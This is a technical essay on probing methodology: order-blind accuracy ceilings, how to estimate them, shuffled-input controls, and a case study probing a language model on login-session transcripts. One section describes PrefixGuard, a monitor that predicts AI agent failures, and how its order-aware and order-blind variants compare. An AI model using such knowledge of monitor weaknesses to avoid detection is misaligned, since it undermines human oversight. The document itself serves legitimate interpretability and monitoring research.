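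*uxyv* = *u*[*x*, *y*]*yxv* = (*u*[*x*, *y*]*u*⁻¹) · *uyxv*.

The part in brackets is a commutator, of *uxu*⁻¹ and *uyu*⁻¹, so it belongs to *K*. Swapping two neighbours therefore keeps the final state in the same coset, and since repeated swaps can produce any ordering, every ordering ends in that coset. Mathematicians who study products of group elements use this fact routinely. For example, Avelar, Brochero Martínez and Ribas (2025) state it in the preliminaries of *On minimal product-one sequences of maximal length over the non-abelian group*.

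If *K* has *f* members, the orderings of a bag can end in at most *f* states. Their probabilities add up to 1, so the largest is at least 1/*f*, and so is the ceiling. Zhang and Li prove that the ceiling equals 1/*f* only when every bag that can occur is equally likely to end in each state of its coset.

For rearrangements of three or more objects, *K* consists of the even ones, which an even number of swaps can produce. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) note in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a combined rearrangement is odd exactly when it contains an odd number of odd events. Counting the odd events is therefore enough to rule out half of the arrangements, which leaves 3 of the 6 arrangements of three objects and 60 of the 120 of five objects. The bounds are 1/3 and 1/60, both twice chance.

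The ratio of the bound to chance differs in other groups. With only the even rearrangements of four objects, there are 12 states, *K* has 4 members and the bound is 1/4, three times chance. With only the even rearrangements of five objects, *K* contains all 60 states and the bound equals chance.

#### How quickly long sequences approach the bound

The bound is a minimum, and the ceiling for short sequences can be far above it. Suppose three objects are in a row, and each event is equally likely to be A, which swaps the first two, or B, which swaps the last two. With two events, the ceiling is 75%, because only the bag with one A and one B is ambiguous. For any even number of events *n*, the counts from the algorithm add up to

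*C* = 1/3 + (3^(*n*/2 + 1) + 1) / (6 · 2ⁿ).

The order-blind ceiling is 62.5% for 4 events, 45.2% for 10, 36.1% for 20 and 33.5% for 40. A researcher who used the 33.3% bound as the baseline for a probe on ten-event sequences would therefore set the baseline about 12 points too low.

Unbalanced bags remain far from the bound even when the sequence is long. With one A and nineteen Bs, the objects can end in only two arrangements, which are equally likely, so the ceiling for that bag is 50%. Such bags are rare when A and B are equally common, but they would matter if B were much more frequent.

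When each event is equally likely to be any rearrangement in the group, Zhang and Li prove that the ceiling never rises as the number of events *t* grows, and that it exceeds 1/*f* by at most

(1 − 1/*f*) · √((*t* + 3) / 2^(*t* + 1)).

For 20 rearrangements of five objects, this puts the ceiling between 1.67% and 1.99%. Zhang and Li also calculated how far the ceiling exceeds 1/*f* for ten smaller groups, with up to 24 states. At 17 events, the difference was between about 0.015 and 0.31 percentage points, so 1/*f* is a very good approximation there. They found that many transformers trained on such tasks settle near this accuracy on long inputs, which is relevant to the permutation experiments in a later section.

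The guarantee doesn't cover tasks that use only some of the rearrangements. In one of Lee's tasks, a document lists up to 1,000 room swaps between pairs of five people, and the model has to give everyone's final room. If the ten possible swaps are equally likely, the ceiling after two swaps is 70%, because order matters only when the swaps share exactly one person, which happens 60% of the time. The bound of 1/60 holds for any number of swaps, but finding how close the ceiling comes to it takes a separate calculation. For 20 swaps, the table would take about 36 billion steps, which is slow but feasible.

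The bound also depends on what the probe predicts. If it predicts only one person's room, there are five possible answers, so the ceiling cannot be lower than 1/5, however many swaps the document contains.

### Choosing the test cases

Each set of test sequences for a task has its own ceiling, and researchers can lower it by choosing sequences in which order matters more. The ceilings for the lock with equally common events are as follows.

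| Events | All sequences | Ambiguous bags only | Matched reorderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 81.9% | 33.3% |
| 20 | 98.4% | 97.2% | 33.3% |

In the last column, all the final states possible for a bag are equally frequent within that bag. For 10 and 20 events, the column includes only bags that can end in all three states.

The lock becomes a worse test as sequences get longer, while rearrangements become a better one. Nearly every random sequence of 20 events contains two failures in a row, so always answering "locked" is right 98.3% of the time. An order-blind method can do only slightly better, and even a perfect probe would beat the order-blind ceiling by less than two points.

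#### All sequences

Testing on every sequence, at the frequencies the source gives them, measures how well the probe does on the data of interest, but the sequences with unambiguous bags don't help separate a probe that uses order from one that doesn't. The headroom over the whole test is the headroom on ambiguous bags multiplied by the share of sequences that have such bags. For the three-event lock, this is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, or 25 points.

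#### Ambiguous bags only

Removing the unambiguous bags increases the headroom without changing how the remaining orderings divide between states. For example, *whack a mole with a broken hammer* used a test of login sessions with six possible states, where the ceiling on ambiguous positions was 60.4%. The section after next describes that experiment.

The result then applies only to sequences with ambiguous bags. A probe that does well on them might still fail on FFF or RRR, which the test no longer includes. The selection also changes how common each state is. Over all eight three-event sequences, "one failure" is the rarest state, but over the six ambiguous ones the three states are equally common. The accuracy of always guessing the most common state therefore has to be recomputed along with the ceiling.

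Researchers should choose whole bags, because dropping individual orderings, for instance to balance the final states across the whole test, changes the probabilities within a bag. Without FFR, for example, the bag of two Fs and one R is split evenly between "locked" and "one failure", and its ceiling falls from 2/3 to 1/2. Dropping orderings is legitimate, but researchers then have to compute the ceiling from the sequences that remain.

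The ceiling changes with the selection, so raw scores from different test sets are hard to compare. To make them comparable, Garg divides the probe's gain over the baseline by the headroom. Suppose a probe scores 90% on all eight lock sequences and makes no mistakes on FFF and RRR. It recovers 15 of the 25 points of headroom, or 60%. On the ambiguous bags alone, the same probe scores 86.7% and recovers 20 of 33.3 points, also 60%.

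Garg demonstrated the problem with small transformers that learned to combine the results of simulated scientific studies. Making the individual studies noisier lowered the probe's *R*² for one hidden quantity from 0.64 to 0.40, but it also lowered the best *R*² attainable from the full input from 0.82 to 0.47. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so its lower *R*² was not evidence that the model had lost track of the quantity.

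#### Matched reorderings

The strictest choice is to include the same number of sequences from each bag for every final state it can reach. If a bag can end in *k* states, an order-blind method is then right for 1/*k* of its sequences, whichever of those states it answers. For the three-event lock, a researcher could pair RFF with FRF, and FRR with RRF. Each of these bags can end in two states, so the ceiling is 1/2. The four-event bag with two Fs and two Rs can end in all three states, so its ceiling is 1/3.

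Shuffling a bag at random and keeping only the orderings that end in the right state works for short sequences but can be very slow for long ones. With the counting table, a program can instead build an ordering backwards from the chosen bag and final state. At each step, it chooses the last event *a* and the state *p* before it with probability proportional to *N*(*m* − *a*, *p*), removes *a* from the bag and continues from *p*. Every ordering that ends in the chosen state is then equally likely.

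Matching sacrifices the most generality, because the test may consist mainly of sequences that hardly ever occur. With ten Fs and ten Rs, only 11 of the 184,756 orderings leave the account open. Ten of these end in "one failure", and only one, FR repeated ten times, ends in "no failures". That one sequence would make up a third of the cases in a matched test on this bag, and a probe could learn to recognise it without tracking the state.

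Bags with four Fs and sixteen Rs are much better, with 560 orderings that end in "one failure", 1,820 in "no failures" and 2,465 in "locked". Sequences with these counts make up less than 0.5% of the total when F and R are equally common, but 22% when one event in five is a failure. I think it is usually better to change the event rates first and then match the states within bags, because the matched test stays closer to sequences that the source produces.

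Matching within bags removes only the information in the counts. On the latch, it lowers the ceiling to 50%, but the last event still determines the state.

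## Estimating the ceiling when the source of the events is unknown

Researchers who study server logs or natural text have a sample of sequences but don't know the probabilities that produced them. The order-blind ceiling depends on the probability of each final state given the bag, so they have to estimate the ceiling from the sample. Two simple estimates err in opposite directions, so it is useful to compute both.

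### Why the plug-in estimate is too high

The plug-in estimate uses observed frequencies in place of the unknown probabilities. The researcher groups the sequences by bag, finds the most common final state in each group, and calculates the share of all sequences that end in their group's most common state.

This share overestimates the ceiling on average, because the researcher picks the most common state for each bag after seeing the results. Suppose a fair coin decides the state, so the true ceiling is 50%. If each bag occurs once, its only state is also its most common one, and the estimate is 100%. If each bag occurs twice, the two states agree half the time, so the estimate averages 75% (100% when they agree and 50% when they differ). With ten occurrences of each bag, the average is 62%. The excess is about 0.4/√*m* for *m* occurrences, so reducing it to one percentage point takes about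 1,600 occurrences of every bag.

The bias is much smaller for bags that usually end in the same state, because the excess comes only from samples in which a less likely state happens to be the most common. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, prove a bound for two states. If one state has probability *q* and the bag occurs *m* times, the average excess is at most the smaller of

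*q*(1 − *q*) / (|2*q* − 1| · *m*) and √(π / 2*m*).

Their examples are pictures that several people label, where each picture corresponds to a bag and each person's label to the final state of one sequence. For 10,000 pictures with about 50 labels each, they show that the estimate is at most 0.28 points too high on average, compared with 55.7 points under an earlier bound. Almost all of those pictures were easy to label, which helps keep the bound low, so it would be higher for bags whose orderings split evenly between states.

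In real logs, the main problem is that bags rarely repeat. With 30 types of event, there are about 28 trillion possible bags of 20 events. Nearly every session may then have a unique bag, which makes the plug-in estimate close to 100% whatever the true ceiling is.

### Why a trained classifier usually scores too low

The other approach is to train a classifier on the event counts and score it on held-out sequences. This works even if bags rarely repeat, because the classifier can generalise from similar bags. Its answers depend only on the bag, so its true accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, but its measured accuracy can exceed it by luck. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) notes this problem for tests that draw one random outcome per input. The score therefore needs a confidence interval.

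A classifier can score below the ceiling because it has too little training data. The simplest classifier for counts memorises the most common state for each bag. The table compares this classifier's average accuracy on new sequences with the average plug-in estimate, for the coin (true ceiling 50%) and for the two-failure lock's bag of two Fs and one R (true ceiling 66.7%).

| Times the bag occurs in the sample | Coin, plug-in | Coin, new sequences | Two F, one R, plug-in | Two F, one R, new sequences |
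|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 77.8% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 50% | 68.7% | 61.8% |
| 20 | 58.8% | 50% | 67.2% | 64.5% |
| 100 | 54.0% | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

*Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* (Braga-Neto, 2009) gives the general result for this classifier. Averaged over possible samples, its plug-in accuracy is never below the ceiling, and its accuracy on new data is never above it. Either bound can fail for a particular sample.

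A classifier can also fall short of the ceiling because it is too simple. The toggle, for example, has an order-blind ceiling of 100%. With six events, each equally likely to be a press or a wait, the best linear classifier is right only 65.6% of the time, because it can only answer "on" above some number of presses and "off" below it, or the reverse. A probe that scored 90% would beat this classifier but give no evidence that the activations carry order. It is therefore sensible to train several kinds of classifier, including non-linear ones, and use the one that does best on separate validation data as the baseline.

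Ushio and colleagues show that averaging the probabilities a classifier assigns to its own answers can give a badly wrong estimate of the ceiling, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies. For example, 3 of the 8 three-event lock sequences end in "locked". A classifier that always gives "locked" a probability of 3/8 is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence in its answer is 62.5%. But the order-blind ceiling for predicting whether the account is locked is 87.5%.

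### Reporting both ends

The most informative report gives both numbers as a range for the ceiling, with the trained classifier's score as the lower end and the plug-in estimate as the upper end. Suppose they are 71% and 79%. A probe that scores 68% gives no evidence of order. A probe that scores 76% beats this order-blind classifier, but a better one might match it. A probe that scores 85% is probably above the ceiling, if the sample is large enough to rule out luck. The probe and both estimates should use sequences from the same distribution, and the probe and the classifier should preferably be scored on the same held-out sequences.

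*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses a similar bracket to estimate how accurately any model could predict the emotion that a person assigns to a text. With seven emotion categories and only about 3.4 labels per text, the plug-in method puts the best possible accuracy at 74.2%, while a method designed for small samples puts it at 60.9%, so the same model could look close to the limit or far from it. Inoshita therefore accepts a claim only if it holds at the less favourable end of the bracket. For a claim that a probe beats the order-blind ceiling, the less favourable end is the plug-in estimate.

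Inoshita also estimates the limit and scores the model with separate labels, because reusing the same labels could fit the limit to their noise. If a model beats the limit by more than sampling error, Inoshita suspects a mistake, such as leaked test labels. A probe can legitimately beat an order-blind ceiling because it has access to more than the bag, but the same mistakes would raise its score, so researchers need to rule them out first.

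#### Estimates from similar bags

If too few bags repeat, the upper end is close to 100% and no probe can clear it. Nearest-neighbour methods can give a tighter range by comparing each sequence with others that have similar counts. *ProbabilityBench* describes a version that predicts the labels in one half of the sample from their nearest neighbours in the other half. The accuracy gives the lower end. For two states and one neighbour, a classical result turns an error rate *e* into an upper end of

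1 − (1 − √(1 − 2*e*)) / 2.

An accuracy of 70% then puts the ceiling between 70% and 81.6%. This holds only in the limit of unlimited data, so the range is not a confidence interval.

*Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) reports simulations with two classes in which nearest-neighbour estimates were much more accurate than two alternatives. Keeping 95% of these estimates within a range of five points still took at least 1,000 samples per class, and 2,500 with only four features. Four features would correspond to four types of event, which is few for a real log.

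Researchers can check an estimator on real data, where the true ceiling is unknown, by flipping some of the labels at random, which changes the ceiling in a known way. Renggli and colleagues proposed this method in 2021 under the name FeeBee. With two states and a flip probability *ρ*, a ceiling of *C* becomes *ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*)*C*, so flipping 20% of the labels lowers a ceiling of 75% to 65%. An estimator is unreliable on those data if its estimates do not follow this formula as *ρ* changes.

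Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the check to measures that suit states with very unequal frequencies. One is the balanced error rate, which is the average of the error rates for each state. If the task in the 20-event lock is to predict whether the account is locked, always answering "locked" is right 98.3% of the time but has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as guessing. A probe and an order-blind baseline with almost equal accuracy can therefore differ clearly on this measure.

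### Why merging rare events changes the question

Merging rare types of event into a single type called "other" makes bags repeat more often, which reduces the plug-in bias. It can also lower the true ceiling, but never raise it, because any method that uses the merged counts could work from the full counts.

Suppose a log also contains page views, which have no effect, and a rare event D, in which an administrator immediately locks the account. If the researcher merges D with page views, a session with F, R and D has the same merged bag as one with F, R and a page view, but only the session with D ends in "locked". A probe could distinguish the two sessions using activations that encode only whether D occurred, and could therefore beat the merged ceiling without any information about order.

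A classifier trained on merged counts is still order-blind, so its score is still a valid lower end of the bracket for the original ceiling. Merging may even improve the score, because the classifier has fewer bags to learn. In one example Braga-Neto calculates, with 20 training cases, the average error fell as the number of groups increased to 16 and rose after that. But the plug-in estimate from merged counts is no longer a valid upper end, because the ceiling for the full counts may be higher.

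It is usually better to keep all the event types and restrict the test to bags that occur often, for example at least 20 times. The researcher should choose the bags by their frequency, not by their final states, and score the probe on the same bags. The result applies only to common kinds of session, but exceeding the ceiling still requires information about order.

### Order-blind baselines for text and logs

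Averaging word vectors, an old way to build an order-blind baseline, scored 70% in the word-order test described earlier. Adi and colleagues also tested LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time, and the best reached 91%. But 70% is only a lower bound on the order-blind ceiling, because a reader who knew English well could probably put the words of many shuffled sentences back in order. The 21-point gap therefore does not prove that the LSTM's vectors encode order.

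The shuffled-sentence version of the test gives stronger evidence. Knowing English does not help a reader guess a random order, so the order-blind ceiling is 50%. The averaged vectors scored no better than this, but the LSTM's accuracy dropped only slightly. The LSTM's vectors must therefore have encoded the order.

*Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* (Kodner and Gupta, 2020) used scrambled text to examine a test for syntax. In that test, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen trained LSTMs further on 20 sentences that shared a structure, such as "the cake that the baker baked". The models then predicted new sentences with that structure better, and improved less on other structures. Prasad et al. took this as evidence that the models represent syntax.

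Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with the same LSTMs but scrambled the words of the 20 extra training sentences. For six of the seven sentence types, the models still improved more on intact sentences of the matching type. A simple model based on runs of up to four words also passed for six of the seven. Both effects were smaller than in the original study, but the test required only a difference of any size. The LSTMs had first been trained on normal text, so they were not order-blind. The result shows that a model could pass even when the extra training sentences had no syntax.

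*ETH-TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark built from records of Ethereum transactions, applies the same idea to event logs. It compares a small neural network that averages vectors for the events in a transaction with a Transformer that reads the events in order, and with a version of the Transformer that receives the same events shuffled. A Transformer trained and tested on randomly shuffled events is a useful baseline because it has the same architecture as the ordered one. The shuffle has to vary unpredictably between sequences, because a model could learn to undo a fixed rearrangement.

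#### PrefixGuard

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that warns when an AI agent is about to fail. The monitor turns each step of the agent's record into a list of word frequencies, assigns the step to one of 16 or 32 learned event categories, and passes the categories to a GRU, a network that updates an internal state after each step. As a control, the researchers averaged the word frequencies over all the steps so far and gave the average to a network with no sequential state. This control ignores the order of the steps but keeps some word order within each step, because the frequencies include pairs of neighbouring words.

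Both monitors predicted whether the run would fail within a given number of steps, called the horizon. The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is higher when a monitor ranks runs that are about to fail above the others. The GRU scored higher than the order-blind control in only 9 of 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. The table gives its lead in percentage points. The last column is for another GRU, which reads the word frequencies instead of the event categories.

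| Benchmark | Average over horizons | Three-step horizon | Three-step horizon, direct GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | +2.44 | +6.0 | +5.3 |
| τ²-Bench | −2.37 | −4.6 | +1.5 |
| SkillsBench | +0.51 | +6.1 | +9.5 |
| TerminalBench | −1.78 | +0.9 | +3.3 |

At horizons of 16 steps or more, the GRU's advantage disappeared or reversed. An ideal monitor with the ordered record would do at least as well as any monitor without it, so the negative results must come from how the GRU was built or trained. Neither result shows that order is harmful or irrelevant at those horizons. The event categories explain part of the shortfall, because the direct GRU beat the control on all four benchmarks at the three-step horizon.

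The positive results do not show that the GRU tracks a state either. At the three-step horizon, a network that received only the latest event category scored 0.841 on WebArena and 0.604 on SkillsBench, while a GRU trained on the same categories scored 0.838 and 0.591. The GRU's lead over the order-blind control on these two benchmarks may therefore come from knowing which step was last, although a step's record can contain some earlier context. The control also averages over the steps, which discards their number and leaves it with less information than the full bag, so its score is only a lower bound on the best order-blind score.

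### Feeding shuffled text to the model

A different kind of control shuffles the input to a model trained on ordered text. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses this method to measure how much word order helps prediction. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B predicted 30 tokens after up to 1,024 tokens of earlier context, either intact or shuffled. Barenholtz measured how much each extension of the intact context improved the prediction, then subtracted the improvement that the same tokens gave when shuffled. Across ten collections of text, the remaining benefit per token fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance.

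This difference measures how much a particular model gains from order, not how well the best order-blind method could do. The models learned from ordinary text, which almost never resembles a thousand shuffled tokens, so they may make poor use of words that a predictor trained on bags of words would use well. The subtraction would then exaggerate the value of order. Probes have the same problem. If a probe's accuracy falls when a researcher shuffles a log, the original activations may have carried information about order, or the unfamiliar input may have disrupted how the model encodes even the counts.

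The results can also depend on the particular shuffle. For French talks, Barenholtz estimated a rate of decay of 1.43 with one shuffle per context and 1.16 with the average of 20. Barenholtz excluded distances below ten tokens, because one or two tokens can hardly be shuffled.

How a researcher can use a shuffled log depends on its label. If the label is still the final state of the original log, a probe trained on the shuffled logs is order-blind, so its score is another lower bound on the ceiling. If the researcher knows the task's rules and recomputes the state for the new order, the shuffled logs become a new test. Every ordering of a bag is then equally likely, so the counting method from the previous section gives the exact ceiling for each bag, even though the source of the original logs is unknown. This ceiling applies only to the shuffled logs, which may include sequences that never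 happen in practice, such as a logout before any login.

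## Running the comparison: a language model reading login sessions

The 60.4% ceiling mentioned earlier comes from an experiment, published in August 2026, that tested whether a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, keeps track of login sessions. The probe beat the ceiling by about 20 points. It also failed to tell two of the states apart, which the author took as evidence that the model does not count failed logins. The first result is fairly secure, but the second is much harder to interpret.

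### The sessions and the probe

The sessions follow a login protocol that is slightly more complicated than the two-failure lock.

- An agent may read at any time, but may write only while logged in.
- Three failed logins lock the account for good.
- Logging out resets the number of failures to zero.
- Breaking a rule puts the session in a "rule broken" state, which it never leaves.

A session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, rule broken, or logged out with zero, one or two failures. Any two states differ in what can happen next. For example, another login attempt is legal after two failures but breaks a rule if the account is locked.

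The session text never gives the state, and the third failed login produces the same error message as the first two. Order matters partly because a logout resets the count. A session with three failed logins, one successful login and one logout can end in at least three ways, depending on their order.

| Order of events | Final state |
|---|---|
| login, logout, fail, fail, fail | locked |
| fail, login, logout, fail, fail | two failures |
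| fail, fail, login, logout, fail | one failure |

The author generated about 4,000 sessions as agent transcripts, with tool calls, results and irrelevant material. Qwen read them without acting. The author recorded the activations at several layers at every event, then trained a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, on them to predict the current state.

No session appeared in both the training and test data. Neighbouring positions in a session share most of their text and often their state, so splitting the data by position could have let the probe recognise a session from training and repeat its state. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), which probes an AI agent's activations for signs that a run will fail, takes a similar precaution by grouping its data by task.

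### Scores on all positions and on ambiguous ones

The author compared the probe with several predictors that had no access to the activations. A position is a point just after an event, and it is ambiguous if the events so far form an ambiguous bag.

| Predictor | All positions | Ambiguous positions |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common state | 20% | not reported |
| Classifier that sees only word counts | 76.9% | 53% |
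| Order-blind ceiling | not reported | 60.4% |
| Probe on the activations | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The most informative comparison is with the ceiling on ambiguous positions. The probe scored 20.4 points higher there than any order-blind method could, so the activations must carry some information about order. Knowing the latest event could account for part of the gap, as the next section explains. The word-count classifier scored 7 points below the ceiling, so using it as the baseline would have made the gap look like 28 points.

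The score on all positions is less impressive than it looks. The write-up gives no ceiling for them, but the other figures limit what it can be. Let *a* be the share of positions that are ambiguous, and assume that both word-count scores come from the same classifier and test. The classifier cannot have scored more than 100% on the unambiguous positions, so

76.9 ≤ 53*a* + 100(1 − *a*),

which means that *a* is at most 49%. An order-blind method can always be right on unambiguous positions, so the ceiling for all positions is 100 − 39.6*a*, or at least 80.5%. The probe's 88.6% is therefore at most 8 points above the ceiling, even though it is almost 69 points above the most common state. If fewer than 29% of the positions were ambiguous, it would be below the ceiling.

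The write-up does not state how many positions were ambiguous or how the author computed the ceiling. If the author used observed frequencies, the ceiling is probably a little too high, which would make the true gap larger.

A more serious question is which events the author counted. Once an account is locked, reading is the only thing the agent can do without breaking a rule, so sessions with many reads may be more likely to be locked. If the author left reads out of the bags, the probe could have gained an advantage just by counting them. This would mostly help it recognise the locked state, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

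### Controls on the probe

#### An untrained model

The author repeated the procedure on a copy of the model with random weights. The probe scored much lower on this copy, and its scores fell with depth. The difference suggests that training, not just the architecture, made the state readable.

Untrained networks can be strong baselines because they still pass on much of their input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* gives an example for ELMo, an early language model with two main layers. Linear probes identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy from ELMo's first layer, 96.6% from its second, and 96.3% from an untrained network that received the same word vectors.

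The untrained-model control cannot replace the order-blind ceiling. An untrained transformer is not order-blind, because its activations depend on where the words are, so a probe on it could in principle beat the ceiling. A trained model that only counted events could also easily beat an untrained one without encoding the order of those events.

#### Meaningless labels

The author also trained the probe on random labels that depended only on the wording of the transcript. This adapts Hewitt and Liang's control task, in which every distinct word keeps one random part of speech wherever it occurs, so the probe has to memorise the labels. In their experiments, a linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 71.2% on the random labels, while a small neural network scored 92.8%. On the real task they scored 97.2% and 97.3%, so the network's real score is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes than the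 linear probe's.

In the login experiment, this control suggested that the high scores in early layers came partly from memorised templates. The probe was most accurate at layer 4, but the author used layer 18 for the later analyses. Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo. A probe on the first layer was 0.6 points more accurate than one on the second, but the gap between its accuracy on the real task and on the control task was 5.4 points smaller. They suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of each word, which is easier to read there.

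The choice of layer 18 is reasonable, but the control does not prove that the layer 4 score is misleading. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Its probing method scored 74.48% on such labels, which would make it the least selective method tested, although another test had suggested the opposite. The random labels depend on word identity, which activations do encode. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that the control task is unlike real language because a word such as "love" must always be a noun or always be a verb, so the best strategy is pure memorisation.

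For the login sessions, memorised wording could raise the score on new sessions only if the wording was related to the state. The most direct check is to train the probe on some templates and test it on others. The author repeated the experiments on a second set of sessions, with different wording and the rules stated at the start, but does not report training on one set and testing on the other. It is also unclear from the write-up whether the 88.6% and 80.8% come from layer 18.

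#### Labels shuffled within a group

Control labels are most useful when they target the shortcut a researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by using only the position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

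In the login experiment, the equivalent would be to shuffle the true states among positions with the same bag, separately in the training and test data. This keeps the link between counts and states but removes the link between order and states. A probe cannot score above the plug-in ceiling on the shuffled test data, except by luck. Its real and shuffled scores come from the same activations and the same kind of probe, so the difference between them shows how much it gains from order.

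### Testing whether the gap could be luck

The write-up gives no confidence intervals. To calculate one, a researcher should compare the probe and the order-blind method on the same positions. For each position, let *d* be the probe's score minus the order-blind method's, where a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. The average of *d* is the gap. If the ceiling is known exactly, the researcher can score the order-blind method by its probability of being right, such as 2/3 for the bag of two Fs and one R in the two-failure lock, so that its lucky and unlucky guesses don't affect the gap.

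*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends using such paired differences to compare two language models on the same questions. If both models tend to do badly on the same questions, the differences vary less than they would if the models' scores were unrelated.

Positions from the same session are not independent, however. If the probe misses a logout, it may be wrong at each of the next five events. Miller gives a standard error for paired differences that allows for this. With *n* positions in total, it simplifies to

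SE = (1/*n*) · √( Σ_c (Σᵢ (*d*_ic − *d̄*))² ),

where *c* runs over sessions, *i* over the positions in a session, and *d̄* is the average difference. Errors that occur together in a session add up before the squaring, so they increase the result. The effect can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for groups raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

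A researcher can also resample whole sessions:

1. Draw sessions at random with replacement, until there are as many as in the test set.
2. Keep all the ambiguous positions in each drawn session and calculate the gap.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

The order-blind method's answers should stay fixed across resamples, because choosing the most common state for each bag again in every resample would add to the plug-in bias. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling 200 groups of related comparisons instead of the 1,200 individual comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11–27%.

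*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a formula that helps in planning sample size. If each group has *m* items on average and the correlation between items in a group is *r*, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With four ambiguous positions per session and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so 1,000 positions give only as much information as 400 independent ones.

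Sampling error is a much less likely explanation for the 20-point gap than a mistake in how the author defined the bags. Even if the positions in a session were perfectly correlated, so that each session counted as one observation, 100 test sessions would give a 95% interval of about ±8 points around 80.8%, treating the ceiling as exact. Under the same assumptions, roughly 15 sessions would be enough to exclude 60.4%. The test set almost certainly contained more than that, since there were about 4,000 sessions in total.

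### When the probe cannot separate two states

The probe was least accurate on "two failures", which it identified 70% of the time, compared with 96% for states such as "logged in" and "zero failures". It often confused "two failures" with "locked". On ambiguous positions, with the choice restricted to these two states, it was right only 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better than 50%. When the session began with the rules, accuracy on this choice rose to 56%.

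Whether 50% is the right comparison depends on how the author selected the positions. If 60% of them were locked, always answering "locked" would score 60%, and the order-blind ceiling would be at least that high. A probe at 50.8% would then have missed even the information in the counts, which would suggest a problem with the probe. The write-up gives neither the share of locked positions nor the order-blind ceiling for this pair of states.

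The number of positions also matters. With 100 independent positions, the 95% interval around 50.8% would run from about 41% to 61%, so the model could still have a modest ability to separate the states. With more than about 270 positions, the 56% in the second set would be significantly above 50%, so the model might carry a weak signal when it knows the rules.

#### Uneventful turns

The positions were then grouped by the number of uneventful turns since the last failed login. These turns don't change the true state, but they had a large effect on the probe.

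| Uneventful turns | "Two failures" read correctly | "Locked" read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 59% |
| 2 to 4 | 34% | not reported |
| 5 to 8 | 10% | up to 96% |

The author interprets this as the model becoming more certain that the account is locked as the transcript goes on. But the two columns have to be read together, because a probe that always answered "locked" would score 0% in one and 100% in the other. The average of the two is 70.5% with no uneventful turns. If the 96% belongs to the longest group, the average there is 53%. So after a delay, the probe distinguishes the states less well and answers "locked" much more often.

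The 70.5% average shows that the activations contain some information that helps separate the two states just after a failed login. This is consistent with the 50.8%, because the table seems to include unambiguous positions. If nobody has logged in or out, two failed logins mean "two failures" and three mean "locked", so the total number of failures is enough. At ambiguous positions, the probe needs the number of failures since the last logout.

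The lean towards "locked" might come from the probe's training data rather than from the model. Suppose equal numbers of sessions enter the two states. In each turn, one in three sessions leaves "two failures" through another login attempt, but only one in ten leaves "locked" by breaking a rule. After three uneventful turns, sessions still in "locked" outnumber those still in "two failures" by 2.5 to 1, and after six turns by 6 to 1. A probe that could read only the time since the last failure would therefore learn to answer "locked" after a delay, even if the model did not track the account's state.

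These rates are invented, and the write-up does not report how common each state was after each delay. Training the probe on equal numbers of the two states at every delay would test the explanation, as would comparing the probe with a predictor given only the delay. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* uses a similar baseline, whose only inputs are the position in the text, its logarithm and the number of turns so far.

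#### Possible causes of a null result

A probe that scores no better than guessing can do so for several reasons.

| Possible cause | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The activations do not distinguish the states | Rule out the other causes |
| They do, but in a form or place that the probe cannot read | Try non-linear probes and other positions |
| The probe had too few training examples | Plot its accuracy against the number of examples |
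| There is no headroom | Compute the ceiling for the same positions |

A lack of headroom cannot explain the probe's score of 50.8%. If the order-blind ceiling had been close to 100%, the probe could have scored well from the events alone, without their order.

The probe may have had too little data. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) notes that larger datasets make such tests more reliable. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 activations at each position and layer. An unregularised linear probe with that many inputs can usually fit any labels, even random ones, on up to 1,537 training examples. It can therefore score perfectly in training and still do no better than chance on new sessions. The author had many positions overall, but possibly far fewer that were ambiguous between "two failures" and "locked".

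The information might also be in a form that a linear probe cannot read. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf with 72 combinations of task and model. In five of them, adding a vector to the activations steered the model's output even though three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to find the answer.

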